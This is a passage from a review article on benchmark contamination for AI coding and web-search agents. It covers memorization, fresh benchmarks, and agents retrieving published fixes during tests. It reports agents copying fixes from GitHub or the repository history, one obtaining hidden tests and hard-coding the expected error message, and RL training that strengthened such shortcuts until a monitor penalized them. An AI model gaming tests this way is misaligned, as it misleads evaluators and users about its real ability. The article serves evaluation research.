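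But some of what the model lost was probably ordinary knowledge of the library. Chen and colleagues found that effort on the fresh tasks rose most in old, widely used repositories, even though the model could not have seen those fixes. A developer who knows Django would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. Project size may matter too, since an agent that gets lost has more code to search in a large project.

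A separate test, in which agents answered questions about code instead of fixing bugs, supports this interpretation. On 144 questions about three repositories, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's answer-quality score from 70.4 to 65.7, but DeepSeek's by only half a point. Renaming can evidently lower a model's score even when it has no fix to remember.

The 11.2 points therefore estimate how much familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories raised GPT-5.4-mini's score. Inflation could be smaller, because some of that familiarity would also help with new bugs. It could also be larger, if the model can still identify some bugs despite the disguise and reproduce memorized fixes. Disguising a set of new Django bugs would help separate familiarity with the library from memorized fixes, because the model's training data would include the library but not the fixes.

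### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) leave the tasks unaltered but try to identify the exposed ones and recalculate the score without them. Their method relies on the fact that companies usually train on recent copies of repositories. If a project was in the training data and an old fix was still in its code at the training cutoff, the model has very likely seen the fix.

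The first stage tests whether the model has seen the repository. Wu and colleagues find snippets that recur within it, cut each one off before a distinctive word and ask the model to continue. They prefer words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the preceding text. If *h* is the chance of a correct continuation for a repository the model has never seen, then the chance of getting *k* or more right out of *n* is:

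**Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *h*^*i* × (1 − *h*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n***

If *h* were 0.1, for example, a model would complete 6 of 20 snippets correctly by luck only about 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues use a version of this count that gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

In the second stage, they look for the fix in the repository as it stood at the model's training cutoff. The fix counts as present if each of its parts closely resembles the corresponding code. If the comparison is inconclusive, they copy the code from the cutoff version into the buggy version and run the benchmark's tests. This finds fixes that developers have since rewritten without changing how the code behaves.

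The method performs well on open models with known training data. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, it identified about 98% of the exposed tasks and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. Wu and colleagues found 78.9% of the benchmark's fixes in The Stack v2, the public code collection they used as the reference for these models. The earlier search for duplicates in StarCoder's data, which could miss fixes inside later versions of a library, found only 10.6% of the tasks.

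For closed models, the first stage doesn't separate any tasks, because every model tested appeared to have seen all the repositories. The classification then depends on the second stage, which uses only the model's cutoff date and the project's history. This stage can miss fixes that appeared in older copies of the code, and it doesn't check issue discussions. Some of the tasks classified as clean may therefore have been exposed too.

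### Whether the removed tasks were easier

Removing the flagged tasks lowered the pass rate by up to 11.8% of its original value among the ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025. On the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, the largest drop was 55.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination affects Multi-SWE-bench more severely.

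The two drops are almost the same size in percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands harness fell from 70.4% (352 of 500 tasks) to 62.1% (108 of 174), a drop of 8.3 points, or 11.8% in relative terms. Llama 4 fell from 15.6% (20 of 128) to 6.9% (4 of 58), a drop of 8.7 points, or 55.9% in relative terms. Llama 4's relative drop is far larger because its initial score was low.

Neither drop equals inflation, because the removed tasks may have been easier than those that remained. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each fix would take a developer, so the two groups can be compared for Claude Sonnet 4:

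| Estimated time to fix | Removed tasks | Solved | Remaining tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 137 | 88% | 57 | 75% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 170 | 67% | 91 | 65% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 17 | 47% | 25 | 24% |
| Over 4 hours | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| All | 326 | 75% | 174 | 62% |

The removed tasks were easier on average. Tasks that take one to four hours made up 5% of the removed group and 14% of the remaining group. If the remaining tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, and the agent kept its pass rate at each difficulty level, it would have scored 65.1% instead of 62.1%, a drop of 5.3 points instead of 8.3. The change in mix therefore accounts for more than a third of the drop. For the top submission, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, the same correction reduces the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2.

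This correction makes Llama 4's drop on Multi-SWE-bench slightly larger. But Llama 4 solved only four of the remaining tasks, so a few more successes would change the result considerably. In both benchmarks, tasks with the same difficulty label may still differ, since a fix that nobody has touched for years may belong to simpler code than one that developers later rewrote.

Wu and colleagues argue that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder, because scores drop most, in relative terms, on the harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the evidence comes from 42 tasks that take one to four hours. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 8 of the 17 removed tasks and 6 of the 25 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All ten submissions show a drop in this group, but most use related models and all attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

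Wu and colleagues also find that newer models depend less on contaminated tasks, since the relative drop in score shrinks from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 10.3% for GPT-5. In points, the drop shrinks only from 9.5 to 7.4. Most of the decline in the relative figure comes from GPT-5's much higher starting score, by which its drop is divided.

Exposure did not always help. All ten leading submissions failed on 30 of the tasks with exposed fixes. On 16 of these, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong part of the code. For example, one task needed a one-line change to Django's time-zone code, but the agent edited a function in another file. Remembering a fix is of little use if the agent doesn't recognize where it belongs, which fits with the amount of searching that renaming caused.

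### Collecting fresh tasks

A benchmark made of new bugs avoids having to work out which old ones a model has seen. For SWE-rebench, staff at the cloud company Nebius continuously collect GitHub issues and the pull requests that resolved them. They take pairs from after the models' training cutoffs, filter them for quality, difficulty and reproducibility, and package each one with the software needed to run it (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The collection had 860 Python tasks in June 2026, sorted by month.

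Nebius' *SWE-rebench*, the post that launched the benchmark, promises to use the same harness for every model and to record which tasks predate a model's release. The website marks a result as potentially contaminated if any task is older than the model. This rule is strict because training data usually ends some time before a release. The site also reports averages over repeated runs, because SWE-rebench found that an agent's results can vary significantly between runs.

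SWE-bench-Live (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) also continuously adds newly released issues. Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks are smaller and cover fewer types of bug than the older collections.

A bug in a public project stops being a new task once maintainers merge the fix, because the solution is then public. Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark avoids this with 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch for 91 open-source repositories. Datacurve never submits the solutions to the original projects, according to Epoch AI. DeepSWE's graders check how the program behaves without requiring a particular implementation, so an agent doesn't fail for choosing a different function name.

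The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard for February 2026, last updated that April, has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.4% and GLM-5 at 62.8%. The top eight entries were within five points of each other, too close to rank reliably with so few tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was at the bottom with 33.3%. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes a later set of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May.

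### Why a gap between old and fresh scores is not inflation

The gap between a model's scores on old and new tasks doesn't measure contamination alone, because the tasks themselves also differ. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the SWE-rebench tasks that Chen and colleagues used, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the SWE-bench Verified tasks lowered the score by only 11.2 points. Even if that whole drop came from memory, 18.3 points of the gap would remain. Some of the remainder could also come from memory, if the model still recognized some disguised tasks. But SWE-bench Verified relies heavily on Django, while SWE-rebench draws from many projects and filters its tasks by difficulty.

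Scores on two fresh sets of tasks can differ almost as much. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on SWE-rebench in January 2026 and 58.5% in February. Contamination is unlikely to explain the 20.6-point rise. The tasks were different, and Nebius had also changed the test in between. It removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped a limit of 80 steps per task. For some tasks, it also began to supply the names and descriptions of functions that the hidden tests call.

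That last change affects comparisons with older benchmarks. On a fresh task, no model can have memorized an unstated name such as `edit_only`, so a test that requires one lowers every model's score. Supplying the names raises scores on fresh tasks even though the agents are no more capable.

A better comparison would use new issues from the same repositories, as Liang and colleagues did when they tested whether models could name the right file. It would also need evidence that the new issues are as difficult as the old ones, for example from having people attempt both sets.

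### Whether browsing agents search or confirm

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes such a human comparison for agents that answer questions by searching the web. The established benchmark, BrowseComp, has questions with short answers that should take a long search to find. The researchers suspected that agents often start with a remembered or guessed answer and use the web only to confirm it.

They first removed all tools and gave each of six models four attempts per question. Each model answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. The models could evidently answer many questions without searching, but it is unclear whether they had seen the questions or simply knew the facts. The researchers argue that broad knowledge is enough to explain the result. Coding benchmarks raise a similar question of whether a model knows Django in general or already knows a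 particular fix.

Next, they took a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection and deleted every document that supported the correct answer. The agents could still search, but found only irrelevant or misleading material. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without any search. The researchers take this as evidence that agents depend on search for confirmation. The result also shows that agents often give up a correct answer when they can't find support for it, which may be reasonable for an agent that is supposed to check its facts.

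More than half of the search queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This suggests that the models' guesses directed much of the searching. But people also search by guessing and checking, so a high share of queries based on guesses doesn't by itself mean that the agent already knew the answer.

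To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one obscure fact from the preceding 90 days, such as a minor software vulnerability or a sports result. Separate reviewers searched for older pages that would give away the answers and discarded any question for which they found one. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Nine models' scores fell by 27 to 36 points. The researchers summarize the drop as 25 to 40 points, but it was only 23.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

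A separate group of people attempted questions from both sets, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is much better evidence of equal difficulty than the coding comparisons provide. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, and harder questions probably don't explain most of that drop. The comparison can't rule out a problem that affects only software, such as a search tool that handles very recent pages poorly.

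The agents also searched for longer on the new questions. They answered many BrowseComp questions after only a few searches, but these quick answers largely disappeared on the new ones. Similarly, coding agents explored more when Chen and colleagues removed the familiar names.

*LiveBrowseComp* also concludes that scores on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict how well agents search. The rank correlation between scores on BrowseComp and on the new questions was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, also an older benchmark. That difference is modest given only 11 models, and models that did well on the old questions still mostly did well on the new ones. BrowseComp scores were much less accurate as a measure of how often an agent would find an answer it didn't already know.

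## Finding the published answer during the test

Disguising a task or replacing it with a newer one limits how much a model's memory can help. However, an agent may still find the published fix during the test, in the repository's history, on the web or in a copy of the benchmark. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, fixes remained in the repository history in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro.

An agent can sometimes infer from its environment that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

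### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Jain's article comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. To measure how often agents retrieve published fixes, Cursor had another agent audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. For each run, the auditor read the task and the full record, but not the result, and judged whether Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known answer.

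Opus 4.8 found the published fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history. In a few cases, agents went further. One found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

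Cursor then ran the models again in a sealed environment. It removed the repository's history until grading and blocked the network except for downloads from approved package registries, which agents need to install software. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
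|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

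Drops of this size can change how models compare. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the standard environment and last in the sealed one. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard environment but only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappears.

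The drop also depends on the model's effort setting. For Opus 4.8, it was between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Cursor saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, though the GPT models do not show the same increase. Claude Opus 5 does not fit this trend either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that when Opus 5 had an open network, only 32 of its 642 runs (5.0%) contacted a website that hosts code, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. The tasks also differed from those in Jain's test, because engineers had since repaired many of them. Opus 5 also had little to gain from a published fix, because it solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks with the network closed.

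Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings. It promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, and Jain presents leaks in public benchmarks as one reason to prefer tests that, like CursorBench, use private code. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate that result. The 63% figure deserves more caution than the scores, because it depends on a model's judgment and Jain reports no check of the auditor against human reviewers. Some of the drop in scores may have had nothing to do with published fixes, because the sealed environment also cuts off online documentation.

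### Retrieving a fix without needing it

Like a memorized fix, a retrieved one raises the score only on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed, so testers need to know how many of the same tasks the agent would solve without it.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports such a comparison for an unnamed frontier model. On 351 of the tasks it solved, the model had copied the reference fix word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. These counts fit directly into the inflation formula:

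share of tasks with a copied pass: *e* = 351 / 731 = 0.480

pass rate on those tasks with the fix: *p1* = 1

pass rate on those tasks with GitHub blocked: *p0* = 237 / 351 = 0.675

**inflation = 0.480 × (1 − 0.675) = 0.156, or 15.6 points**

The model lost 114 of the 351 copied passes, or 32%. It could solve the other two-thirds without GitHub.

The estimate could be slightly too high because *p1* is 1 only by construction. The 351 tasks include no runs in which the model copied a fix and still failed, which can happen when it copies only part of a change. The estimate could also be too low because blocking GitHub does not remove copies of the fixes from the rest of the web, where the model may have found some of the 237 solutions.

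Cursor's figures allow a rougher version of the same calculation. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of 731 tasks, or about 637. If it retrieved the published fix in 63% of those passes, it did so in about 401. Its score in the sealed environment was 14.1 points lower, a loss of about 103 passes. If it had retrieved the fix in all the passes it lost, it needed the fix in about 103 of the 401, or about a quarter.

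That assumption may make the estimate too high or too low. Some of the lost passes may have depended on documentation instead of a published fix, which would make the true share smaller. Opus 4.8 may also have solved some tasks in the sealed environment that it had failed before, which would hide part of the loss and make the true share larger. Even so, the result is close to the 32% from the GitHub comparison. Both results suggest that the agents could have solved most of the tasks whose fixes they retrieved.

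Reading the 63% as the share of undeserved passes would therefore overestimate the problem about fourfold. But inflation of 14 or 15 points is still large on a benchmark where companies compete over differences of a few points.

Retrieving a published answer, like recalling one, probably helped most on tasks whose hidden tests require details missing from the instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that engineers later found such requirements in 141 of the 731 tasks. Some of the 114 lost passes may therefore be due to defects in the tests as well as the model's limited ability.

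A third comparison comes from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate project by Zheng and colleagues to repair the same benchmark. They blocked websites that host code and hid files related to the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while 15 failures became passes.

The 15 changes help separate the effect of blocking from chance. Agents' results vary between runs, so some tasks will change from pass to fail even if the test stays the same. But chance alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, and the difference of 171 is far too large for that. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the difference would be 23.4 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this came from retrieval, because hiding the test files may also have lowered the score.

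### Two results for Claude Opus 4.6

In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) studied only one route to the answer, the repository's history. With internet access turned off, they ran models on SWE-Bench Pro in the benchmark's public containers (packaged test environments) and in cleaned containers with the same working files but no later history.

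| Model | Drop in points | Public containers | Cleaned containers | Tasks passed after viewing the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.87 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.66 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.32 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 5.33% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.12 | 58.57% | 57.45% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.88 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | 54.00% | 54.50% | 0.21% |

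The last column counts a task only if the agent displayed the exact change that fixed the bug and then passed. It leaves out cases where the agent learned the fix from a neighboring change or a later release, which may be why Opus 4.6 lost more points in the cleaned containers than its figure in that column. GPT-5.4 viewed the fix and passed on 5.33% of the tasks but lost only 3.32 points, so it probably didn't need the fix every time. The scores of seven other models in the comparison changed by less than 0.7 points.

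The 6.87-point drop that Gupta and colleagues found for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Cursor's result, a drop of under 1 point for the same model on the same benchmark. Other things being equal, Cursor should have found the larger drop, because it removed both the history and web access, while Gupta and colleagues removed only the history.

Chance is not a good explanation either. Let *p* be the probability that Opus 4.6 solves a given task in one run. The average of *p* over all tasks is the ordinary pass rate, 57.45%. Gupta and colleagues also report that at least one of two runs succeeds on 63.10% of the tasks. The difference between these two figures is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task:

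average of *p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.6310 − 0.5745 = 0.0565

standard deviation of the difference between two single runs of the benchmark = √(2 × 0.0565 / 731) = 0.0124, or 1.24 points

Chance would rarely move such a difference by more than about 2.5 points, or two standard deviations. Cursor does not report how many times it ran each task, but even with a single run in each environment, chance would be unlikely to hide a drop of nearly 7 points. Gupta and colleagues' estimate is more precise because they ran every model five times.

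The containers may have differed. Gupta and colleagues used the public ones as released. At least some of Cursor's copies also contained later history, since Opus 4.8 found fixes there in 9% of its runs. But if Cursor's copies contained the fix for fewer tasks, Opus 4.6 would have had fewer fixes to find.

Differences in the harness and the prompt seem a more likely explanation. Gupta and colleagues used their own harness, set Opus 4.6 to maximum effort, and told it to explore the repository, reproduce the bug and think at length. These instructions could lead an agent to look through the project's history more often than Cursor's did.

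In the same study, changing the prompt made one model's apparent inflation ten times as large. With the default prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.40% in the public containers and 49.68% in the cleaned ones, a drop of 1.7 points. When the researchers told it to consult the project's history before editing any file, its score in the public containers rose to 66.81%, 17.1 points above the cleaned result. Some of the gain may have come from older history, which developers legitimately use to understand code. Even so, a much smaller difference in prompting could account for the 6 points between the two results for Opus 4.6.

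Both results may therefore be correct for their own setups, but neither shows how much Opus 4.6's scores are inflated in general. Running Cursor's harness in both sets of containers would show whether the containers or the harness caused the results to differ.

Leaked history also complicates Gupta and colleagues' main claim that their harness matches or beats the scores companies publish. They report a better result for Opus 4.6, 57.45% compared with Anthropic's published 53.4%, but the model scored only 50.58% in the cleaned containers. Qwen3-Coder Next fell further, from 57.75% in the public containers to 43.39% in the cleaned ones, slightly below the 44.3% its developer reported. That drop of 14.4 points, measured with the default prompt, is about twice the maximum of 6.9% that Gupta and colleagues give in their summary.

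### Agents that search the web for answers

Agents that answer questions by searching the web can find published answers in the same way. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when a search returns a source that is derived from the test and gives away the answer, such as a page with the question and its solution.

Three of Perplexity's search agents were tested between May and June 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has difficult questions from many academic fields; SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. A question counted as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

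When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again, accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam was about 0.034 × 0.15, or half a percentage point. That is small, but they point out that it can affect rankings when leading models are within a point or two of each other.

Asking the same questions twice can also reveal an effect that comparing different questions would miss. On GPQA, blocking Hugging Face lowered the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on the contaminated questions. With the site available, the agents had done no better on these questions than on the others. The contaminated questions were probably harder for Sonar Deep Research to begin with, and the leaked answers hid that difference.

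Hugging Face is only one possible source of answers. In another experiment, Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages, including copies and discussions of the questions, had helped. The evidence is indirect, because newer pages also contain ordinary information and the date filter misses pages without a recorded date. The risk also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face in the same period.

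Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across more of the web. They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three degrees of exposure:

- The search results include a page that appears to be connected with the benchmark.
- The agent opens a page with the wording or the source of the question, but not the answer.
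- The agent opens a page with both the question and the answer.

The highest reported inflation is 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to come from comparing the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its accuracy on the 77 for which it found no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). On two of the six question sets, the agent did better on the questions without such pages than on the full set. Differences in difficulty between the groups of questions could explain results in both directions.

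A page with the actual answer turned up for only three of the 149 questions. The agent answered all three correctly, so these leaks added at most 2.0 points to its score. The detection method may have missed some leaks, since it found only 83% of the known cases when checked on another of the six sets. But the evidence for a full 4 points of inflation is weak.

Leaked answers were much more common in MedMCQA, an older set of questions from medical entrance exams. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of these questions online and got about 95% of those right. It clearly used the answers it found. In one run on MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, it found the question on a homework-help website, abandoned its own reasoning, and adopted the answer given there.

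Google's Gemini Deep Research often retrieved published answers it mostly didn't need. On the first 100 questions of MedQA, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search as a whole, including any help from the leaked answers, added only two points. The same rate of leakage could have added far more on a harder test, where the model could answer fewer questions without searching.

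### Normal engineering or a learned shortcut

Jain calls the retrieval of published fixes reward hacking, a term for earning a high score without doing the intended work. The term is arguably too harsh. A developer who runs into a bug in an open-source library will often search for an existing fix, and using one the maintainers have published is usually safer than writing another. Gupta and colleagues describe looking through a repository's history as part of ordinary exploration. Jain also accepts that some tests should leave the web and the history available, to measure how well an agent uses everything around a codebase.

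This argument is a better defense of the agent's behavior than of its score. Companies and their customers use benchmark scores to judge how an agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A pass that depends on a published fix is weak evidence of that, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to every case in Cursor's audit, because copying an expected error message from the hidden tests isn't normal engineering in the way that searching for an upstream fix is.

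The opposing view is that models learn to look for answers because training rewards it. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the behavior in successful attempts becomes more likely. If success means only that the tests pass, a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes training one of its own models with later history removed from the repositories and the network turned off for tasks that did not need it. The model still retrieved solution material in 4.3% of its attempts. These attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts in which the model searched the repository's history passed slightly less often than average, at 56.6%. That is expected when the history no longer contains the fix, although the model may also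 have searched more on harder tasks.

The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that reduced the reward when the model looked for the original solution or took similar shortcuts. In the results, a clean pass is one in which the monitor detected no shortcut:

| Benchmark | Clean passes without and with monitoring | Shortcut passes without and with monitoring | All passes without and with monitoring |
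|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

Much of the rise in clean passes may reflect a change in how the model solved the same tasks rather than a gain in ability. Without monitoring, a task the model could have solved on its own counts as a shortcut pass if the model looked up the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, monitoring removed shortcut passes on about 20.5% of the tasks, yet the total pass rate fell by only 3.6 points. This is consistent with the retrieval comparisons, in which agents could solve most of the same tasks without the published fix. The small drop doesn't directly measure how often the model needed the fix, because the two versions of the model had different training.

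The results during training are better evidence for the learned-shortcut view. Without monitoring, the overall pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes depended on shortcuts, and clean passes fell sharply late in training. This did not happen with monitoring. Training on test results alone can therefore strengthen the habit of looking for answers, at least in this model.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) also argues that the behavior is a learned shortcut, because most of the models tested kept looking for answers where none were available. But the study counts routine browsing of a project's history as honest work, and it found almost no attempts to look for answers by Claude Opus 4.8.

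The two views are compatible. A model could learn from ordinary programming data that developers look up existing fixes, and reinforcement learning could then make it look them up more often because this helps it pass the tests. The Qwen results support the second step for one company's model. They do not show how Opus 4.8 or Composer 2.5 acquired the habit, which would require comparable training records from Anthropic and Cursor.

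## Practice on similar tasks and what carries over

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to copy published fixes, but it also teaches skills that don't depend on them. In a typical training task, the model receives a repository and a change request, edits the code and earns a reward if hidden tests pass. SWE-bench and its successors grade agents the same way. A model trained like this has had a lot of practice at the kind of task in these benchmarks, even if it has never seen the tasks themselves or their solutions.

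*HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three public training sets for issue fixing, which contain 491 to 5,016 example runs from 10 to 128 repositories. Companies' own collections may be much larger.

This practice raises *p0* and *q* in the inflation formula, the pass rates the agent achieves without having seen the answers, so it is not contamination in the strict sense. A practiced agent should also do better on a bug reported last week. But its score can still overstate how broad its ability is, because the model may have learned habits that suit one format, such as reproducing the reported bug, making a small change and running the existing tests. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which more than 70% of real requests to coding agents asked for something other than fixing an issue.

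### Public puzzles for training, private puzzles for testing

Companies filter their training data to remove copies of test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes dropping any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with an evaluation. Some answers remained in the training data anyway. On one question from AIME, a high school mathematics competition, the model had to add 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the question, which it had evidently memorized.

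Filters that look for benchmark tasks in training data don't remove practice on similar tasks, and aren't meant to. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A newly written task in a benchmark's format would pass this check.

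The same system card contains a small example of a model practicing on similar tasks without the answers to the ones it was tested on. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids related by a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. Anthropic first said it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, it said it had used both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not been trained on. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on that set.

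The correction matters because a score on the public test puzzles could have come partly from memory, while the 80.0% is much harder to explain by memory. That score shows that Opus 4.5 can solve new puzzles of a type it has practiced, but not how well it would have done without the practice. This is a limitation because the benchmark is designed to measure reasoning about novel patterns.

Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a second set of puzzles for which it had no specific training. This was 42 points below its score on the first set, but the difference doesn't measure the benefit of practice, because the second set may be harder and practice on the first may have helped with the second.

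### From a new task to a new kind of work

A score after training is less informative when the training tasks are too similar to the test tasks or too different from them. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience on business tasks, describes both problems. An agent may improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a failure to improve doesn't show that the agent can't learn.

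For coding agents, the main kinds of transfer can be put in rough order of distance:

1. **New task:** another bug in a repository the model trained on.
2. **New repository:** the same kind of work in a different codebase.
3. **New harness:** different tools, prompts and control software.
4. **New kind of work:** writing tests or building a library, for example, after training on bug fixes.

A test can combine several of these changes. For some models, a new harness may matter more than a new kind of work. A rare programming language, or an environment with unstated rules such as ARC-AGI-3, would take the test further from familiar tasks.

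In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how gains from training change with distance from the training problems in competitive programming, where each solution is a single program. They trained a small Qwen model on 64 problems using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it earned a reward for any program that passed the tests. For a fair comparison, they used versions from each method that solved about 60% of the training problems.

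| Test problems | Score before training | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems | 26% | 35 points | 35 points |
| The same problems, solved in C++ instead of Python | 24% | 30 points | 17 points |
| The same problems with a different story | 29% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Different problems of the same type | 24% | 9 points | −5 points |
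| Recent problems chosen without regard to type | 22% | 13 points | 0 points |

With reinforcement learning, the gain fell from 30 points to 10 when the problems had a new story, even though the same program would still have solved them. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on recognizing the problem. After that, the gains do not clearly decline, and the last three are too close to rank with only 64 problems in each row.

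The model trained by imitation had more trouble switching from Python to C++. On average, 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to copying surface patterns from Python. When they trained on 256 problems instead of 64, the two methods performed about equally on the most distant problems, so the advantage of reinforcement learning on those problems may not be general.

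### Six benchmarks before and after training

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested transfer with a much stronger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change an existing repository, and in the other 700, it had to produce a specified result from the command line. Hidden checks graded every task.

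The reward gave partial credit for new behavior but none if the model broke anything:

**reward = requested checks passed / all requested checks, or 0 if any existing test fails**

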